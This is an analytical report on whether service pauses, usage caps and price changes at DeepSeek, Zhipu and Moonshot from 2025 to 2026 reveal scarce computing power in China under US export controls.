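# Capacity shortages at Chinese AI firms as evidence of scarce computing power

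## Why do outsiders read shortages for clues about Chinese computing power?

Computing power (compute) is the main physical input to modern artificial intelligence, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that supply it. Outsiders struggle to establish how much compute Chinese AI developers have, because the developers rarely publish chip counts, some of their chips arrived illegally, and others are in data centres abroad under private contracts. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect signs. When a company pauses sales of its model, caps each customer's use, or blames a slow quarter on a lack of chips, analysts treat this as evidence of how many chips the company, or even the country, has. This evidence matters politically as well as commercially, because the case for the American restrictions depends on their leaving Chinese developers with less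 compute than they would otherwise have.

Five companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, lets anyone download its models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, runs a large cloud business and trains its own models. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, also rents out cloud computing, trains the Qwen models and designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head.

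### Compute, training and serving

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. It performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. People measure compute by counting chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), or the total calculations a job needs.

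AI firms divide these chips between two jobs, training and serving. In training, software feeds a model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to shrink the error. Serving, also called inference, uses the finished model to answer people's requests. Both jobs process text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token and serving takes two, because serving skips the work of correcting errors.

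For example, DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or a little under two months. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, which also count as training compute but which outsiders almost never see. By the same rule, serving the model will have used as many calculations as that training run once it has processed about 44 trillion tokens for users, three times the number it was trained on. Serving continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and grows with the amount they use it.

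Training and serving also suit different hardware. A large training run needs thousands of chips that continuously exchange results, so the links between them matter a great deal. An operator can split serving among many small groups of chips, and memory speed often matters more for this work than arithmetic speed. A company can therefore have plenty of chips suited to serving but few that are good for training.

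### Four ways to get compute

The simplest way for a Chinese firm to get compute is to buy American chips legally, either before a restriction takes effect or in a version that the rules still allow. Smugglers bring in an unknown number more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of such diversion.

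Chinese firms can also use domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line, followed by those of Alibaba's T-Head and others. American rules affect these too. The October 2022 controls covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which holds back Chinese factories. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, warned that using certain Ascend chips could itself break American law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

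Finally, a Chinese firm can use chips in a data centre outside China, whether its own or someone else's. For years, US export rules allowed this. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the policy to an advisory opinion of January 2009. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. A company that could not legally import an H100 could rent one in a third country, send its data there and bring the trained model back to China.

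### The export controls since 2022

The first controls on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. They covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia kept selling there with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls too.

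Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. It was therefore poor for training models but fairly good for serving them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the government reversed its position and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

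By then the Chinese government had turned against the purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then pressed companies to avoid the chip. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told the largest technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

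President Trump went further in December 2025, when he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that it would refuse such exports with case-by-case review. The US government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

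Most of the chips seem not to have reached the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed people. Beijing was withholding approval for large imports even though Chinese technology firms wanted the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes a partial loosening of the restrictions, but most licensed chips still had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, also according to unnamed people.

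On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne noted that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong estimate of a stock of 600,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s, so either sales were far larger in earlier quarters or the estimate is too high.

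In autumn 2026, a Chinese company that wanted H200s could have American approval and still be waiting on its own government. It would be short of chips, but an observer would be wrong to blame the shortage entirely on American controls.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas compute

Washington narrowed the rental route on 19 November 2026. The new rule, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), addresses "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for artificial intelligence.)

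The licence requirement applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. Changing the use of chips already in place can also require a licence. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts selling large volumes of computing power to a Chinese firm, the owner or operator has to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the rule is not formally a ban, although its stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability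 to train advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users and are a large part of what Chinese internet companies run.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, which is the source of the commonly reported figure of roughly 750 H100s. Nvidia's later B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it.

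That threshold is low for training. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 had the same arithmetic speed as H100s, and together they come to about 2.7 times the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading one job over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. An operator could still run separate sites below the limit, but they would probably be more useful for serving or small experiments than for a large training run, which needs its chips closely connected.

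Data centres that were already providing such volumes before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and public comments stay open until 19 January, so the details may still change. Until mid-November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips abroad in bulk if it had the money and found a willing provider, and those already renting have not yet reached the deadline. The rule therefore cannot have caused any shortage in 2024, 2025 or most of 2026, except perhaps where a company or its provider anticipated it and held back.

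### Shortage and scarcity

When DeepSeek stopped accepting new prepaid credit from customers in early 2025, it was almost by definition short of chips. The pause does not show that DeepSeek could not buy more, though that was a natural conclusion to draw.

Suppose a firm rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and each chip can serve a million tokens an hour. The firm charges $1 per million tokens. At that price, customers want 1,500 million tokens an hour, but the firm can supply only 1,000 million, so it announces limits on use and a third of the demand goes unmet. Thousands of idle chips are available to rent at $2 an hour, but the firm doesn't rent them because each would bring in only $1 an hour. If it raised its price to $3 per million tokens and demand fell to 900 million tokens an hour, it could lift the limits without renting more chips.

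That is a shortage, meaning that demand exceeds what a firm can serve at its current price. Under compute scarcity, by contrast, a firm cannot get more suitable chips at ordinary market prices because something restricts the supply. In the same example, if customers still wanted 1,500 million tokens an hour at $3, each extra chip would earn $3 for a cost of $2, and the firm would want to rent 500 more. If export controls or Beijing's import limits prevented it from doing so, the firm would face compute scarcity, but its customers would see the same notice as in an ordinary shortage.

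Chips can also be scarce without causing a visible shortage. A firm that cannot get more chips may raise its price until demand fits the chips it has, so no queue forms, the firm posts no notice, and a count of shortages would miss the scarcity. Some shortages also have nothing to do with price or restricted supply. A model can become popular overnight, and even a firm with money and willing suppliers needs time to install chips and connect them.

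A shortage notice concerns one service at one time, but outsiders want to know a firm's whole stock of compute, and above all how much of it is free for training. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, of which 12,000 train its next model, 5,000 run a chatbot and 3,000 answer requests from paying software developers. If demand from developers exceeds capacity and the company caps their use, outsiders learn that 3,000 chips were too few for that service that week, but nothing directly about the other 17,000. The company may have judged its next model worth more than the lost sales and accepted the shortage to protect its training compute. Or the 12,000 may already be too few, with nothing to spare. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how the company divides its chips and what it would pay for more of them, but usually only the price it charges customers is public.

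## What happened when DeepSeek ran out of serving capacity?

In mid-January 2025, DeepSeek seemed to have spare serving capacity. It told developers that it did not limit how fast they could send requests through its API, the paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model, and warned only that answers might take longer when its servers were busy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the lack of a limit surprising in *DeepSeek API Docs*, because he knew of no other company that sold access to a language model without one.

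DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, two days after Willison's note. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it uses many more tokens than V3 on the same question. Within a week, DeepSeek's free chatbot was at the top of Apple's App Store. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* cites an estimate of 21 million daily users about three weeks after the phone app came out. ChatGPT had 1.46 million at a similar point after its launch.

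The service started to fail on the evening of 27 January, China time. DeepSeek (2025) opened an investigation on its status page at 21:33. At 00:19 it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and said it was limiting new registrations, though existing users could still log in. New users temporarily needed a Chinese phone number, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

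On 6 February DeepSeek stopped letting customers add prepaid credit to their API accounts. Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quotes the English notice, which begins, "Due to current server resource constraints, we have temporarily suspended API service recharges". DeepSeek said this was to prevent "any potential impact on your operations" and added, "Existing balances can still be used for calls." *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out* (Ning, 2025) reports that the top-up button was grey and did nothing when a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai tried it.

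V3's promotional prices ended on 8 February, in the middle of the shortage. The input price rose from $0.14 to $0.27 per million tokens, and the output price roughly quadrupled to $1.10. DeepSeek had already announced both the date and the new prices when it released V3 in December 2024, although Silicon UK attributed the increase to the surge in demand.

DeepSeek resumed top-ups on 25 February, after 19 days. A company representative warned customers in a WeChat group that server resources would still be tight during the day, The Japan Times reported. The next day DeepSeek announced discounts of 50% on V3 and 75% on R1 between 12.30am and 8.30am China time, which brought both to $0.55 per million output tokens, according to Chen's *AI by night*. The night rates lasted until 5 September 2025, according to Blockchain News (2025).

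### Why stop selling credit but honour old balances?

Prepaid credit is a claim on future tokens. A customer who bought $100 of credit in January could use it at any time for about 710 million input tokens from V3. If DeepSeek had kept selling credit during the surge, each sale would have brought in cash but also added to the work it owed, when its servers were already failing to keep up. Closing the top-up page capped the amount of paid work DeepSeek still owed, which could then only shrink as customers spent their balances.

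The price rise two days later further reduced how many tokens customers could use. Customers hold their balances in money, so a $100 balance now bought only about 370 million input tokens.

DeepSeek could also have frozen existing balances, but that would have cut off companies that had already paid and had built products on its API. Suspending top-ups was still a crude way to manage load. It limited customers' total usage, but they could still all spend their remaining credit at the same time, such as 11 in the morning. A cap on each account would have controlled such peaks better, but DeepSeek had told developers that it had none. The suspension also did not reduce load from the free chatbot, which people could use without credit.

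It is hard to see the pause as a publicity stunt, since DeepSeek was refusing money from people who wanted to pay in advance.

### A surge, an attack, low prices or a lack of chips?

The surge explains why the shortage began when it did, but it explains less well why the shortage lasted. Microsoft had R1 running on its own cloud by 29 January, nine days after the release, so a company with chips available could set the model up quickly. DeepSeek took 19 days to reopen top-ups and still expected to be short of capacity during working hours.

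Attacks explain little of what happened in February. DeepSeek blamed them for the limits on registration but did not mention them in the top-up notice. IsDown's *DeepSeek 网页/API 性能异常(DeepSeek Web/API Degraded Performance)* (2025), an outage tracker's copy of the January incident report, lists the incident as ending on 8 February, 17 days before top-ups resumed. Refusing payments would also do little to stop an attack, since nobody needs API credit to flood a server with junk traffic. There may not have been much of an attack. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have failed to cope with legitimate users and presented the outage as a cyberattack.

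Low prices are a more plausible explanation. At its normal rate, R1 cost about $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, the model that R1 was built to rival. DeepSeek could have raised its price several times over and still undercut OpenAI, but it chose to turn customers away. Its night discounts also support this explanation, because a firm that offers discounts to move work to the night has idle chips then. But low prices only explain why excess demand led to a suspension instead of higher bills. They don't explain why DeepSeek didn't add chips, especially since the figures it published days later on its serving fleet implied that paid use could earn far more than the chips cost.

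The remaining possibility is that DeepSeek could not get more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem than money, but the company did not mention chips or export controls in any of its notices in January or February 2025. The phrase "server resource constraints" could apply equally to a firm blocked from buying Nvidia hardware or one waiting for its next delivery.

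Other companies had the capacity to serve R1. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download and use commercially, and cloud providers quickly began hosting it. Amazon followed Microsoft within a day or so, Huawei's cloud offered R1 on Ascend chips from the start of February, and Tencent and Alibaba added it to theirs. So China had chips that could serve R1 while DeepSeek was turning customers away. DeepSeek may not have been able to rent them at an ordinary price, since a cloud company could sell R1's output itself and keep all the revenue. The open release also let DeepSeek's users get the same model elsewhere, which made the shortage less painful for them and may have made DeepSeek less eager to fix it.

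Demand surged while DeepSeek's prices were very low, and DeepSeek could not enlarge its small fleet of servers within a few weeks. This explains nearly everything in the February record. Scarce compute may well be the reason the fleet was small, but the evidence from that month isn't enough to tell.

### What did DeepSeek say about capacity for V4?

DeepSeek was much more specific in 2026. On 24 April, after press reports of delays to an expected model called R2, it released a preview of V4 in two versions, the large Pro and the cheaper Flash. The company said Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much Pro service it could offer. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, once it had Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes in large numbers.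 A supernode is a cluster of chips with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. V4 would have throughput problems until the supernodes "ship at scale", according to wording quoted in Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

DeepSeek's statement about serving V4-Pro is much better evidence of compute scarcity than anything from 2025. DeepSeek tied its shortage to one supplier's production schedule, and a company that could buy suitable chips on the open market would have no reason to do that. Export controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment both add to the shortage. However, DeepSeek made no comparable statement about chips for training.

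DeepSeek's prices are harder to reconcile with a shortage, because a company short of capacity would usually have little reason to discount so heavily. DeepSeek launched Pro at a 75% discount, according to *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026), and on 23 May it announced that the discount would be permanent. A larger supply of Ascend 950s could explain the decision, but DeepSeek did not disclose whether more had arrived, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro AI* (2026). Competition could also explain it, since Tencent's cloud had offered V4 from the first day.

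DeepSeek then raised its prices, introducing peak and off-peak rates from 17 August, China time, "to allocate resources more reasonably" (DeepSeek, *Change Log*, 2026). Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, calculated that the peak rates were more than four times the old ones and the off-peak rates more than double.

| V4-Pro price in 2026 | Per million output tokens |
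|---|---|
| List price at launch, April | 24 yuan (about $3.50) |
| After the permanent cut, May | 6 yuan ($0.87) |
| Off-peak, from 17 August | $1.98 |
| Peak, from 17 August | $3.96 |

In April, DeepSeek had forecast that its Pro service would get cheaper in the second half of the year. By mid-August, the peak price was higher than the launch price, which DeepSeek had blamed on a lack of compute. Perhaps the supernodes came late, or demand outgrew them. DeepSeek also had a motive unrelated to chips, since it was raising a great deal of money and preparing to go public, as Rai reported. A wish for revenue could explain higher prices at all hours, but the gap between peak and off-peak prices looks like a response to congestion. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours as 9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm China time, Monday to Friday, when offices are open.

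By then DeepSeek had also given up its policy of unlimited requests. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* caps each account at 2,500 simultaneous requests for Flash and 500 for V4-Pro, which suggests that Pro was harder to supply. The caps are not firm, since customers can apply for higher ones at no extra charge. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to DeepSeek's models, decided to bill its own customers at the peak rate at all hours and gave supply as the main reason.

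As in 2025, other companies had capacity to serve DeepSeek's model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) compared eight companies that served the August version of V4-Pro. DigitalOcean, an American provider free to buy Nvidia's newest chips, took 12.1 minutes per test task at a cost of $2.20, while DeepSeek took 21.8 minutes at a cost of $1.77.

DeepSeek also tried to get more out of each chip. On 10 September it released V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, against V3's 37 billion for both. It also needs a quarter of the fast memory the previous version used to keep track of a conversation. DeepSeek (2026) wrote that this "lets us serve more users at a lower cost", and it cut prices accordingly but kept separate peak and off-peak rates. It planned to retire V4-Pro four days later and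 move its customers to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. The stated reason was that the smaller model now performed better, but retiring V4-Pro would also have freed the chips that ran it. DeepSeek reversed the decision after users objected.

### The limits of November 2026

From 15 November, users of DeepSeek's free app and website faced new limits. Some reached a daily quota after less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek reduced the maximum length of pasted text to about 40,000 characters. It also closed long conversations that had been inactive for seven days, according to one version of the notice, or 72 hours, according to another.

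DeepSeek gave users a blunter reason on screen than it had in 2025. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese AI laboratories keep growing with too little compute, reproduces two of the notices. Both open with 由于算力不足, "because of insufficient computing power". One told users that DeepSeek no longer supported long conversations left idle for 72 hours, and the other that it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a file. DeepSeek published no general announcement, and by 17 November it had not told users whether the limits would end.

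Demand was enormous. In the week to 15 November, V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and ranked first there. At two calculations per parameter per token, and treating all the tokens as input, that comes to about 9.5 × 10²³ calculations, or nearly 30% of V3's final training run. The real figure is probably far lower, because programs that work through long tasks send the same text repeatedly, and a server can store its earlier work on that text instead of redoing it. Other companies that host the open model may also have handled part of the traffic.

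But DeepSeek placed the new limits only on its free chatbot, which accounted for none of those 59.2 trillion tokens. An industry insider told Yicai Global that with more users and limited compute, DeepSeek may have to trade off training, the paid API and free chat against one another. On that view, free chat is the obvious place to cut because it brings in no money. Long conversations also take a lot of compute, since the model has to take account of everything that came before.

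DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive for the limits. On 13 November, two days before they appeared, it began selling developers the features that make up its chatbot, such as web search and file reading. It also released a free demonstration program that can import a user's DeepSeek chat history and runs on the paid API. A developer had earlier found code for managing quotas in DeepSeek's website, along with references to a "coding plan", and Yicai Global reported speculation that the company would soon charge consumers. Some users were already offering to pay. A firm with plenty of chips might also restrict a free product just before it started selling a paid one, although it would not need to blame a lack of compute, which is embarrassing to tell customers and investors.

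### Huawei chips in live service

On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives results from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the system reused stored earlier work for most of them. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each was generated at about 138 tokens a second. The chips DeepSeek had been waiting for in April were therefore in use and fast, but DeepSeek did not say how many it was using.

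TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports DeepSeek's own figure for revenue at off-peak prices, which is 118 yuan, or about $16, per chip per hour. A chip that earned this all year would bring in about a million yuan, or some $145,000, several times the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H200. The sample is short and DeepSeek chose it, revenue is not profit, and few chips stay that busy at night. But if DeepSeek had enough paying customers to fill another chip, that chip would probably pay for itself within a year or so even at a quarter of the rate, and the company should want as many more as it could get.

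If DeepSeek still cannot serve its free users, the most likely reason is that it cannot get enough chips. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in October that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. When paying customers are waiting, DeepSeek also forgoes 118 yuan in revenue an hour for each chip that serves free users, so it could use all its new Ascend chips for the paid API and leave the November limits in place.

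## How have Zhipu and Moonshot rationed access to their models?

Zhipu and Moonshot also ran short of serving capacity in 2026, and both turned away people who wanted to pay. Between January and October, one or both firms raised prices, limited how much each customer could use, and let answers get slower or worse.

### Four ways to ration a model

Outsiders can date and measure a price rise exactly from public price lists, but they usually can't tell what caused it. Even a company with idle chips will charge more if customers will pay, and a new model may cost more to run. A high enough price also eliminates any queue that outsiders could observe.

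Turning customers away is better evidence that capacity is tight, because it costs the company money immediately. But a cap on new customers only slows a service's growth. Suppose a company with 100,000 subscribers is gaining 5,000 a day, then caps new subscribers at 1,000 a day. If nobody cancels, it will still have 200,000 subscribers after 100 days. Its serving capacity might double in that time while it turns away most applicants.

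Usage limits are harder to interpret. Any company that sells a model for a flat monthly fee needs a limit, since otherwise a few customers could run programs on it day and night. A sudden tightening is better evidence of a shortage than the existence of a limit. Even then, outsiders can rarely convert the change into tokens, let alone chips, because companies tend to state limits in credits or as percentages of an allowance.

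A company can also let quality fall. Servers process requests in batches, and a bigger batch gets more tokens out of each chip but makes each customer wait longer. The company can also shorten the model's reasoning, or switch to a compressed version that makes more mistakes. It doesn't have to announce any of this, so customers notice only that answers have become slow or poor, which a software fault could also cause.

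### Zhipu from January to October

Zhipu's shortage centred on the GLM Coding Plan, a monthly subscription that lets programmers use its models inside coding tools. These tools need a lot of compute because a single instruction typically leads to 15 to 20 model calls. To fix one bug, for example, a tool may read several files, write a change, run a test and try again, calling the model each time.

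After GLM-4.7 attracted a rush of users, Zhipu's service began to slow down and return errors on weekday afternoons. On 21 January, two weeks after its shares began trading in Hong Kong, the company announced that it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to 20% of the previous level, as Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) reported. The cap took effect on 23 January, and each day's batch went on sale at 10am. Existing subscribers could still renew automatically. Zhipu called the strain temporary but gave no end date. It also promised to crack down on "malicious" use, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*.

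Zhipu's capacity shortages came on weekday afternoons, so it probably had idle chips at night. It later tried to shift work to quieter hours, as DeepSeek did. On the plans it sold until the end of July, a request to its flagship model between 2pm and 6pm on a weekday used three times as much of the customer's allowance as the same request off-peak.

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February and raised its prices the same day. It increased the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers and attributed the change to a rapid increase in users, Li and Cash (2026) reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* puts the increase at 30% to 60% for the plan and 67% to 100% for the API.

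GLM-5 was also more expensive to run. It has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, compared with 355 billion and 32 billion for the previous generation, so each token takes 25% more arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, storing one copy takes at least ten 80-gigabyte H100s, compared with five for the older model. Higher costs could explain a good part of the price rise. The queues are better evidence of a shortage, because they continued after prices went up.

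Neither the cap nor the price rise could relieve the servers quickly. Both measures spared existing subscribers, who were already causing the afternoon congestion.

Later in February, Zhipu publicly appealed to chipmakers, owners of computing power and companies that serve models to become its partners. Chipmakers would get access to its core technical interfaces to tune GLM-5 to their hardware, and firms with large pools of chips would help build a faster serving network. CnTechPost reported that by then Zhipu had expanded its clusters of domestic chips several times and was still limiting sales of the coding plan, but users continued to face queues and delays.

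The appeal suggests compute scarcity, because a company that could order enough chips at the market price would have little need to advertise for them. Zhipu also had fewer options than most of its rivals. The US government had put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it goods covered by American export rules. But Zhipu may also have been short of money. In the first half of 2025, it spent 1.595 billion yuan on research and development and took in only 191 million yuan in revenue, and a partner that brings its own chips saves Zhipu the cost of buying them. The appeal also implies that other companies had chips they could spare, at least at some price.

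Zhipu reopened subscriptions on 31 July and said it could do so because it had kept expanding its infrastructure. 吕 (2026), in the Yicai report *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, adds that the company had established a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips. The Chinese wording does not specify how much of the centre was running.

On 30 July, the day before it reopened, Zhipu replaced its old plans with new ones that measure use in credits based on tokens. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* that the monthly price of the Pro plan rose from 149 yuan to 538 yuan, about 3.6 times as much. Ma, writing in September, did not date the increase but linked it to the credit system and to a newer model, GLM-5.3. Zhipu therefore seems to have ended the restrictions by adding chips and raising the price sharply at almost the same time.

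Zhipu's revenue gives some idea of how fast its capacity was growing before that. It took in 953.9 million yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, and about 825 million of this came from its API and developer platform. Even if that business had earned all of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 and had since doubled every price, it would have been selling more than twice as much service as before. Zhipu may have added chips or used them more efficiently, but either way it was serving far more work in the months when it was turning subscribers away.

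On 2 September Zhipu opened a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's consumer marketplace, to sell the coding plan to a wider public. It probably had capacity to sell at the new prices, since a company still unable to serve its existing subscribers would be unlikely to seek new ones.

Quality was still a problem in October. Zhipu sent compensation notices to coding-plan users who had experienced 降智, slang for a model becoming stupider, and promised to reset their allowances once more after its next model came out, according to 金融界's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026). The short report, labelled as AI-generated, gives no cause. Zhipu may have been serving a compressed model to save compute or may have released a faulty update, so this is weak evidence that it was short of chips.

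### Moonshot's pause after Kimi K3

Moonshot began rationing its API months before it paused subscriptions. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reports that the company had to tighten customers' per-minute token quotas soon after it released K2.5 early in 2026. To secure priority access, some business customers made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars. These were large sums for Moonshot, whose annual recurring revenue had only just passed $100 million.

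Moonshot used prepayments to decide which customers to serve first, and could spend the money on more capacity. Its customers were in effect paying extra for priority, although no public price list included the charge. DeepSeek had refused prepayments in 2025 because each one committed it to more work.

The larger shortage followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July (17 July in some reports). The company's president, Zhang Yutong, said that its annualised revenue then had its largest one-day rise to date, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限* (2026). On the evening of 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions to consumers.

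Moonshot said in an English statement that demand over 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" and added, "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It promised to add capacity as fast as it could and to reopen sales in batches. The wording suggests that Moonshot acted shortly before its servers were full, but Shen also reported that many users had already found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

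K3's size could account for some of that slowness. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, a single copy needs 2,800 gigabytes, the full memory of 35 H100s, before counting the memory used for conversations. Compression could halve that, but Moonshot would still need a sizeable group of chips with fast connections between them for each added copy. Users' complaints about speed therefore don't show whether the service is overcrowded or would be slow even with few users.

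Moonshot went further in its Chinese statement than in its English one, saying that "all available computing resources will be dedicated to serving existing subscribers" (translated in Liu and Zhang (2026), *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). But Moonshot was still selling K3 through its API, so "all" probably referred to the chips it had already set aside for subscribers. The statement therefore doesn't show that Moonshot had moved chips from training to serving.

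The API price also distinguishes K3 from DeepSeek's R1. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) calls the pricing aggressive, but at 100 yuan per million output tokens, K3 cost nearly 17 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro that month. Moonshot stopped selling monthly subscriptions to K3 but kept selling it by the token. This makes commercial sense because API customers pay for each extra token, while subscribers pay the same fee until their allowance runs out.

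A day after the pause, Moonshot apologised for confusing explanations of its plans. Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) told existing subscribers that they could renew, even if they had turned off automatic renewal, and could upgrade from the 199-yuan plan to the 699-yuan one. Upgrades would add load, so Moonshot was still willing to sell more compute to existing customers. New plans were not yet on sale "due to computing capacity constraints", but Moonshot said it was also revising them in response to users' comments, so some of the delay may have been unrelated to capacity.

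Moonshot had reopened sales by 19 October, when Kimi's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* listed five new plans at 49 to 1,399 yuan a month. The pause therefore lasted at most three months and may have been much shorter.

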